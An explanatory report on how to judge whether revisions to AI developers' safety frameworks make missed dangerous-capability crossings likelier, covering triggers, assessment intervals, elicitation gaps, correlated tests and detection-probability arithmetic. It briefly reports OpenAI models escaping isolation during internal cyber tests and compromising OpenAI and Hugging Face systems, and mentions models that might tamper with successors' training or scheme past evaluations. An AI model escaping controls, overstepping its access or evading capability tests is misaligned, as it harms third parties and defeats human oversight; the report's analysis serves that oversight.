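# Judging whether a safety framework revision makes dangerous AI capabilities likelier to go undetected

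## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and missed crossings

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI's dates mostly from December of that year, and Google also has one. Developers revise these documents often. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. Some revisions fix typing errors or reorganise a report. Others change how often or how hard the company tests its models, which can determine whether anyone notices in time that a model has become able to help build a biological weapon.

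Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes what safety frameworks have in common. The developer names capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection, sets up a way to detect when a model reaches them, and plans the protections in advance. The developer also involves outsiders where appropriate.

### What a capability threshold looks like

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers define thresholds in words rather than scores. Anthropic has one for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher of two cyberattack thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), called Critical, covers a model that can "identify and develop functional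 zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google has a threshold for a model that can, at comparable cost, "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" whose job at the company is to make its AI more capable.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement. A benchmark gives a percentage, and someone must then judge whether that percentage means a novice could get real help with a weapon. This can be hard even for the model's developers. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded in its policy change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

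A crossing is the point at which a model reaches a threshold, whether or not anyone notices, but a developer's duties begin when it notices. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its lower level, High, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it wants safeguards during development too. Staff can apply those rules only to a model they believe to be High or Critical. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached no threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable and may develop and release the model, so a wrong assessment lets a dangerous model proceed as an acceptable risk. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if the company concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report is heavily redacted. If the company overlooks the crossing, the policy requires outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit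 Trust, a body separate from the company's board, asks for it.

Some practices partly protect against this. Anthropic keeps its existing defences against weapons misuse in place from one model to the next, and OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold. But OpenAI's approach still requires somebody to predict the crossing.

### How a developer looks for a crossing

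The search starts with a *trigger*, the rule that determines whether a model or version must be assessed. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it may exempt low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers. It reassesses a later version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

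Some rules also fix an *interval*, the growth or time a developer allows between one assessment and the next. Growth here usually means growth in *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, a developer that trains with three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. In October 2024 Anthropic set its interval at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a developer would reach the fourfold mark in about seven and a half months.

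A *capability assessment* is the full round of testing and judgement on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI carried one out on its model Astra in August 2026. On August 7, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on several days of evaluations and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It then gathered more evidence and by September 1 had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

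A *test* is a single measurement within an assessment. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests measures whether a model can troubleshoot the laboratory work involved in making a weapon. OpenAI separates automated tests, which it can run on every model the framework covers, from slower "deep dives" such as trials with human experts or studies in a working laboratory. Either kind can miss a capability that a model has. A test's *sensitivity* is the chance that it detects a capability when the model has it. A test that flagged eight out of ten models known to have a capability would have a sensitivity of 80%.

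Much of that depends on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators may ask the model to reason step by step, give it software tools, train it further, or let it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Repeated attempts alone can change the result. If a model completes a hacking task once in ten tries, a test with a single try will record a failure nine times out of ten, but a user who can recognise a success and runs the model fifty times has a better than 99% chance of getting one (if the attempts are independent). The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a determined user could. OpenAI allows for this gap in principle, since it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

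An *alert threshold* is a test result, set below the capability threshold, that calls for closer study. The *safety buffer* is the distance between the two thresholds. If evaluators believe that models scoring 80% on a virology test can give a novice real help, they might set the alert at 60%, which leaves a buffer of 20 points. They need the buffer because models keep improving between assessments. In Google's framework, the alert is supposed to go off if a model may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment.

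Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at 6× effective compute. A model just short of the alert could then grow by 4× and stay below the threshold, if ability rises predictably with compute, which is a large assumption. Anthropic later dropped the figure, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one.

### When a crossing becomes a miss

*Exposure* is the moment from which an undetected capability could do harm. A *miss* is a crossing that no assessment has found by exposure, and the *detection probability* is the chance that an assessment finds a crossing before exposure. If a developer discovers in June that a model it released in April had crossed a threshold, the crossing still counts as a miss because the discovery came after exposure.

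Exposure to a dangerous capability can begin before a model's public release. For some capabilities it begins roughly at release, since a novice who wants help with a pathogen has to get access to the model first. But in summer 2026, OpenAI's models did damage during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company having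 underestimated what the model could do. Whatever formal level the model had reached, a safeguard was missing because its capability had been underestimated.

Ordinary internal use is another route. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems with wide access inside important organisations, and expects it to apply first within AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raises the more general worry that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

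The remaining kind of exposure is theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it outside the developer's control. Google points out that release or unauthorised modification of the weights may also let people remove the safeguards and reach any dangerous capabilities the model has. The developer does not choose when a theft happens and may not learn of it, so this kind of exposure is the hardest to assign a date to.

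Whether a crossing counts as missed can depend on the date chosen, as with Astra. OpenAI announced the crossing on September 1 and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later with much stronger protections. The crossing was therefore detected before public release. Whether it was missed during internal use depends on when Astra became capable enough and what it had access to before August 7, when OpenAI began applying its new monitoring whenever the model used tools.

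### Who examines a revision

A *screener* is anyone who examines a revision to decide whether it weakens the framework. On paper, company boards are the first screeners. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic also keeps briefed on its risk reports. Google sends updates to what it calls the appropriate corporate governance bodies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework, with a board committee above it.

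Staff can also screen revisions, and they often know more than the board about how testing is done. Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels through which employees can report breaches, but an employee who thinks the framework itself has become too weak isn't reporting a breach. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures.

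Regulators have a growing interest in framework revisions because California and the European Union now have their own requirements for frontier developers. Independent researchers also publicly compare old and new versions. When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but its author was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber."

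A screener has to judge whether a revision lowers the chance that a crossing is found before exposure or only changes procedure. The developer's own description of the change is not enough to decide this. Anthropic describes version 3.1 of its policy as mostly clarification, but in the same entry acknowledges "some substantive changes" to how it defines the AI research threshold. Version 3.4 changed that definition again. Anthropic now would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. The company says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it finds difficult to define. Still, a model that would have counted under the earlier reading no longer counts under the new one. A screener should record that as a moved threshold, separately from any effect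 on the chance of finding a crossing of a fixed threshold.

### The written rule and the practice

A revision alters a text. What finds dangerous capabilities is the testing that people actually do, and either can change without the other.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as repeated attempts or step-by-step reasoning, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the 6× buffer. The company judged that all of this posed minimal risk. The new policy it published at the same time had a longer interval and no fixed buffer. Somebody who compared only the two policy texts would date the loosening to October 2024, but part of it had already happened in practice.

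Companies can also do more than their written frameworks require. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had found that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required one. In August 2026, OpenAI was still rewriting its framework when it made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. Constantin estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% more computation.

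A revision can also change a framework's text without changing what the company does. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy began requiring the company to disclose when it has redacted something from a public risk report, but the company had already done this in its previous report.

Cases are hard to judge when practice may have weakened but no document records it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report was right, OpenAI changed who assesses its models without changing its framework, and a screener who examines only revisions would have had nothing to review.

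### Versions in force in December 2026

| Developer | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, published April 17, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, updated April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Published May 28, 2026 |

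Anthropic's entry is the most certain, because its policy page, last updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), still lists version 3.4 first. This policy differs in kind from its predecessors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the text is inadequate, so version 3.1 may soon be replaced.

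OpenAI's position is the least settled. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December, and its September decision on Astra still relied on the existing thresholds. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, not to replace the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle," which permits testing during development and after release but does not commit OpenAI to it.

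## The four steps at which a dangerous capability can be missed

To judge a revision, a screener has to connect changed wording to a changed chance of a miss. That is easier if detection is split into steps, because most revisions affect only one or two of them. An assessment finds a crossing in time only if:

- (a) the trigger fires for the version that has crossed;
- (b) the assessment finishes before exposure;
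- (c) the tests show the capability;
- (d) the people judging the results conclude that the model has crossed.

Each step's probability assumes that the model has crossed and that the earlier steps succeeded. So *a* is the share assessed by a developer among versions that have crossed, not among all versions. The detection probability is a × b × c × d.

A change to one step can affect a later one. A developer that cuts its testing from three weeks to three days is more likely to finish before release, which raises *b*, but the tests will probably show less, which lowers *c*. Outside evaluators often work under similar time pressure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having little time and limited access to models, and argues that wider access can reduce false negatives, where a test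 misses a capability the model has.

Google's framework has rules for each step. After a round of post-training, for example, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, to help decide whether the new version needs its own assessment. Some developers' policies are less complete. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies, of which nine cover when or how often to test but only seven cover elicitation. At the other five companies, *c* could fall substantially without any policy revision for a screener to read.

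### Reading the results

Step (d) is easy to overlook because the developer already has the evidence by then. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a recent example. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

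In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called exceeding two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, concluded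 from the public evidence that the company had already met it. The disagreement was largely over how to interpret evidence that Anthropic already had.

A developer can also reach the right conclusion by an unreliable method. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A screener estimating *d* should give Anthropic little credit for being right, since the same survey might have produced the same answer about a model that had crossed the threshold.

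Detection ends once someone has read the results correctly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a capability may go undetected, that people may misunderstand its significance, or that other priorities may override an accurate result. The first two are failures of detection. Releasing a model despite knowing that it has crossed a capability threshold is also a failure, but one that better testing would not have prevented.

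### A worked baseline

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the trigger fires for 95% of versions that have crossed, 90% of those assessments finish before exposure, the tests show the capability 80% of the time, and the assessors read the results correctly 95% of the time. The detection probability is then

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65.

The developer misses 35% of crossings, although no single step fails more than one time in five. If a revision drops some of the elicitation work and *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the developer misses about 51%.

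A cut of a quarter in any one step cuts the detection probability by a quarter, whatever the other numbers are. The detection probability also can't be higher than the weakest step. Once *c* is 0.6, a developer with perfect trigger, timing and judgement would still find only 60% of crossings, fewer than before the revision. When a developer offers better governance in exchange for weaker tests, the screener should check whether any improvement in governance could make up for the weaker tests.

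*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does a similar calculation for one claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The claim is that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The illustrative probabilities are 0.6 for noticing the attack within a day, 0.9 for updating the safety case within the next five days, and 0.8 for shutting the model down within one more day. Multiplying these by the probabilities of some supporting assumptions gives a confidence of about 0.2 in the whole claim. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the claim's seven parts.

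They also noticed that a more detailed argument tends to get a lower score, because each added part brings some doubt. A screener who split the old rule into four steps and the new one into seven would tend to score the new one lower for the same reason.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, come closer to modelling missed crossings. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and give the tests a detection rate for each unit of danger. If the rate is constant, the chance of still having missed the crossing when the model is *D* units past the threshold is

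e<sup>−rate × D</sup>.

The rate in their weaker scenario is 0.5, so a model that reaches a danger level of 10 has about an 8% chance of having gone undetected. If evaluators have few good tests for danger above 6, the rate there drops to 0.1 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the tests below 6 are also four times as sensitive, the chance of a miss is only around 10%.

They count a late detection as a detection, so their chance of a miss is lower than the figure a screener needs. They report the delay separately, but for a screener, a crossing is a miss if exposure begins during that delay. Their rates, like those of Barrett and colleagues, are invented for illustration, so neither paper shows how often real assessments fail.

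*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how evaluators can turn results on individual tasks into an overall probability that a model has a capability. A screener can't use that probability for *c*, which requires the probability of the results given the capability, not the probability of the capability given the results. These can differ widely. If hardly any models have a capability, a clean result will usually be right even when the test is poor.

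### How close the models are to the threshold

The detection probability applies only to models that have crossed, so the harm from lowering it depends on how many do. If each new version has a 1% chance of having crossed, the earlier cut in *c* from 0.8 to 0.6 adds about one miss for every 600 versions. If each has a 50% chance, the cut adds one for every 12. A screener could reasonably let the same revision pass in the first case and object to it in the second.

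Developers sometimes argue that their models need less testing because they are far from a threshold. The argument is sound if the models really are far from it, but the evidence for that often comes from the tests that the revision would weaken. Weaker tests make later models look further from the threshold than they are, which then seems to justify the weaker tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating worst-case risks, so existing tests probably already tend to overstate the distance.

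The pace of progress is also easy to misjudge. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If progress doubles in speed, a model that seemed a year from a threshold is six months away. A screener who accepts a cut to testing because models are far from a threshold should therefore ask for evidence of the distance that does not depend on the weakened tests, and should expect the permission to expire.

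### Repeated tests and shared blind spots

A developer may propose to replace one strong test with two weaker ones. If each weaker test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and they fail independently, both miss a capability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Together they catch it 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the single test. In the baseline, this would raise overall detection from 65% to 68%.

The second test adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first. For example, some models might be able to carry out an attack only with software tools, which neither test provides. The two tests together would then catch 60%, the same as one test alone, and overall detection would fall to 49%.

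In practice, the errors of two tests are usually partly correlated. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a formula for two reviewers who each miss a fraction *p* of problems. The share that both miss rises linearly from *p*² when their errors are uncorrelated to *p* when they are perfectly correlated. With *p* at 0.4 and a correlation of 0.4, two tests would together catch about 74% of problems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits that also hold when the two error rates differ. The share that both miss can't exceed the lower error rate, and it can't be less than the product of the two rates unless one reviewer tends to succeed where the other fails.

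Assuming that safeguards fail independently can make the risk look far too small. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. That figure isn't credible for tests written by the same team, run with the same prompts and based on the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like.

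In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independence is lost in practice. He had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. That count is the closest parallel to a missed capability, because evaluators miss a capability only when every test fails to detect it. Judging sentences differs greatly from testing for weapons capabilities, so the exact figure won't carry over. But a developer's own tests probably have more in common with each other than these judges did, since the judges came from competing companies.

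Adding a different kind of test helps only if it catches some of what the first test misses. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing AI overseers from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison) but did not remove their shared blind spot. Even a fairly poor test can be very useful if it finds what the main one misses, as *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues about AI systems that check for hazards people overlook. So a screener should ask which models the first test would miss and whether the second would catch any of them.

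### Comparing both rules on the same models

A developer's past record is weak evidence of whether a new rule is worse than the old one. If a company missed nothing in two years of testing under its old rule, then missed two crossings of a capability threshold in the first year of the new one, the new rule may still be better. It's possible that no model crossed a threshold in the first two years, in which case even a useless rule would have had a perfect record.

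To avoid this, the screener imagines one series of models, decides which of them cross the threshold and how, and applies both rules to that series. Any difference in the results then comes from the rules.

In another invented example, the old rule is the baseline. Under the new rule, the company stops assessing small updates and spends the time it saves on better elicitation, which raises *c* from 0.8 to 0.9 for the models it still assesses. For a series with 20 crossings, the table shows how many each rule would find in time, on average.

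| Crossings that come in small updates | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.0 | 14.6 |
| 2 of 20 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| 6 of 20 | 13.0 | 10.2 |

The new rule is better if fewer than one in nine crossings come with small updates rather than large new models. It is worse above that share, and clearly worse at three in ten.

Using the same series also helps when the inputs are uncertain, as they always are. Suppose the screener estimates that *a* is between 0.9 and 0.99, *b* between 0.8 and 0.95, *c* between 0.5 and 0.9, and *d* between 0.8 and 0.98. Detection under the old rule could then be anywhere from 29% to 83%. If a revision cuts *c* by a quarter and changes nothing else, the range becomes 22% to 62%. The new rule always finds a quarter fewer crossings, even though the ranges overlap, because the true values of *a*, *b* and *d* are the same under both rules. The screener can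 therefore be confident of the direction and rough size of the change while knowing very little about the detection rate itself.

A screener should write down estimates as ranges rather than single figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends this for cyber risk and argues that a single score gives false precision. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes in which each cause has a spread of probabilities. If a screener writes only "65%", somebody will eventually quote that estimate as a measurement.

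### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The probabilities come from judgement, because nobody has observed a large number of models crossing a threshold and counted how many the assessments found. A screener who wants a particular verdict can therefore choose numbers that lead to it.

Attempts to make the guessing more systematic have not solved this. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, how likely various doubts about a safety case were to hold. The panel's estimates were 68% that aggregated scores miss real capabilities, 66% that evaluators bias tasks under pressure, and 19% that models scheme their way past the fine-tuning that evaluators use to draw out their abilities. Repeated runs differed by only a few points, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one small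 model probably share most of their mistakes, and Kohli found little independence even among models from different companies. The 68% is also only the chance that the problem exists, not an estimate of how many crossings it would hide.

Another difficulty with estimating each step separately is that the steps have common causes. Barrett and colleagues point out that several parts of a safety case may depend on the same people and budget. If a screener has ignored such links, the baseline's 65% could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be 60% if the four kinds of failure never coincide, and 80% if the other failures all fall on crossings that the tests would have missed anyway. Cutting *c* to 0.6 lowers that range to between 40% and 60%.

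The objection holds for the level of detection, and anyone who reports that level as a finding is overclaiming. It is much weaker against a comparison. Bova and colleagues concede that accurate numbers will usually be hard to get, but think their model is still useful when evidence shows only how well tests work at one level of danger relative to another. Barrett and colleagues similarly use rough probabilities to decide which doubts to investigate first.

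In the example with small updates, the screener does not need to know *b* or *d*, because the revision leaves them unchanged and they cancel out. The screener does need to know how much the extra elicitation improves the tests and what share of crossings comes with small updates. If the company can support its claim about elicitation, the verdict depends on whether that share is above or below one in nine. The company's records of which past versions brought large jumps in ability would help to estimate the share. If they only narrow it to between 5% and 30%, the screener cannot yet reach a verdict but knows what evidence to ask for.

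## Longer intervals between assessments

A longer interval between assessments mostly affects step (b). A model that crosses a threshold the day after one assessment can stay in use until the next, so a longer interval makes it more likely that exposure happens before the next assessment. Developers have defined intervals in both effective compute and months, so a screener comparing an old rule with a new one often has to convert between them.

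### Turning growth into months

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of *k* is

months = 12 × ln(*k*) / ln(*g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies. Effective compute that grows ninefold in a year grows threefold in the first six months and threefold again in the second.

The ninefold figure comes from an example in a footnote to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which multiplies 3× the training compute by 3× the algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic meant it as an illustration, not a measurement, but it is a convenient baseline. At that rate, a 2× interval lasts about 3.8 months, a 4× interval 7.6 months and a 6× interval 9.8 months. Anthropic's framework has used a 4× interval, and early versions of OpenAI's and Google's frameworks used 2× and 6× respectively, which both companies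 later replaced.

In the footnote, Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. Effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. The same three intervals would be half as long, at 1.9, 3.8 and 4.9 months.

The result depends heavily on *g*, and developers don't always mean the same thing by it. In October 2024 Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, multiplying 4.2 for extra training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal 3 for improvements made after the main training run. At that rate, a 4× interval lasts only 4.7 months. The newer illustration leaves out the last factor, which accounts for most of the gap between 9 and 35. A screener should find out which kinds of improvement the growth rate includes before using it to convert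 between compute and time.

When progress speeds up, a compute interval gets shorter in months, but a fixed calendar interval spans more growth. Six months spans a 3× increase at the ninefold rate and a 9× increase at the 81-fold rate. After that doubling of pace, a company with a six-month rule would have to switch to three months to keep the same protection. Leaving the rule alone has the same effect as moving from six months to twelve at the old pace, though someone comparing two versions of the text would find no change.

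### How fast models are improving now

The most direct evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the published figures rest on eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen interviews with staff, and internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

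METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement uses an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

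To use these figures in the formula, a screener has to assume that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Progress at *r* times the baseline pace then means that effective compute grows by a factor of 9 to the power *r* each year.

| Pace relative to the baseline | Yearly growth | Time to grow 4× | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 9× | 7.6 months | 3.0× |
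| 1.3 (low plausible figure) | 17× | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 22× | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 65× | 4.0 months | 8.1× |
| 2 (overall estimate) | 81× | 3.8 months | 9.0× |
| 3 (high plausible figure) | 729× | 2.5 months | 27× |

At the baseline pace, a six-month rule is stricter than a 4× rule, because six months passes before effective compute has quadrupled. The 4× rule becomes stricter once the pace is above about 1.26 times the baseline. Even METR's low figure is above that, so a company that had both rules in 2024 and kept only the six-month one would now have the looser rule.

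The estimate could be too high. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warnings that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks, or that its earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. The lower figure for all developers fits the second explanation. A screener examining another company's framework should probably start closer to 1.4 than to 2.

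The pace can also be measured without effective compute, using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for models released in 2024 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months in the original estimate. Over a six-month interval, the horizon becomes 3.3 times as long on the faster trend and 1.8 times as long on the slower one. These are coding tasks, which developers work on especially hard, so they may be a poor guide to how fast a model is approaching a biological weapons threshold.

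The formula also assumes that growth is steady. Cotra expects it to accelerate, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If a company began a six-month interval at the ninefold rate and the pace rose steadily to double that by the end, effective compute would grow 5.2× instead of 3×. A screener who used last year's average rate would then overestimate how long it takes to use up an interval.

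### Why effective compute tracks some gains poorly

A compute interval adapts to the pace of progress only if the developer can measure effective compute. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks that would result from training the baseline model with *K* times as much compute. It planned to track this during pretraining, the main training run, using data on subjects such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question.

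The word "pretrained" is the weak point because a developer can make a model far more capable after pretraining without changing its effective compute as measured at that stage. The developer can spend months improving the model with reinforcement learning, give it better software tools, or let it reason for longer before answering. Anthropic knew this, and covered such gains with the calendar part of its rule because it had no better way to measure them.

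Much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned more to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of capability and found a speed-up in three. The model that best fit those three had reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several changes came within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer, so the analysis can't show how much each contributed.

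One-off jumps are a particular problem for the conversion. If a new training method makes a model much better in a few weeks, no yearly growth rate describes the change, and an interval that seemed to have months left may already have run out.

Counting only training compute, the easiest part to measure, would be worse still. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Suppose training compute still triples each year while effective compute grows 81-fold. Everything else must contribute a factor of 27, three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra reaches a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times. If a new assessment were required only after a fourfold increase in training compute, it would come after about fifteen months, by which time effective compute would have grown more than 200-fold.

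A developer could instead estimate effective compute from benchmark scores after all training is finished. That would include the gains from reinforcement learning, but strong models are running out of difficult questions. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which means that models already score close to the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities involved in AI research are becoming harder to measure. A large improvement looks small on a saturated benchmark, so the developer would underestimate growth and start the next assessment too late.

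The safest rule therefore sets both a compute limit and a calendar limit and requires an assessment at whichever comes first. The compute limit shortens the wait when pretraining advances quickly, and the calendar limit covers gains that the compute measure misses. If a revision deletes either limit, the screener should ask what now covers the gains that limit used to catch.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

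Anthropic's first policy required an assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and another every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and new tools. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold requirement but extended the three-month interval to six months. It explained in its change log that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

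Anthropic's record from that first year gives some support to the reason for longer intervals. One round of assessment finished three days late, and Anthropic said it used the extra time to improve the tests. Some of the tests also lacked elicitation, which is the kind of shortcut one would expect from a team in a hurry.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who was comparing AI companies' safety practices, read the change as a weakening, though his main complaint was about the wording. The new policy said that staff would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment, without defining "routinely", and that a full assessment would follow if they found six months of improvements or a fourfold increase since the last one. He thought it would have been better to commit directly to a full assessment at least every six months.

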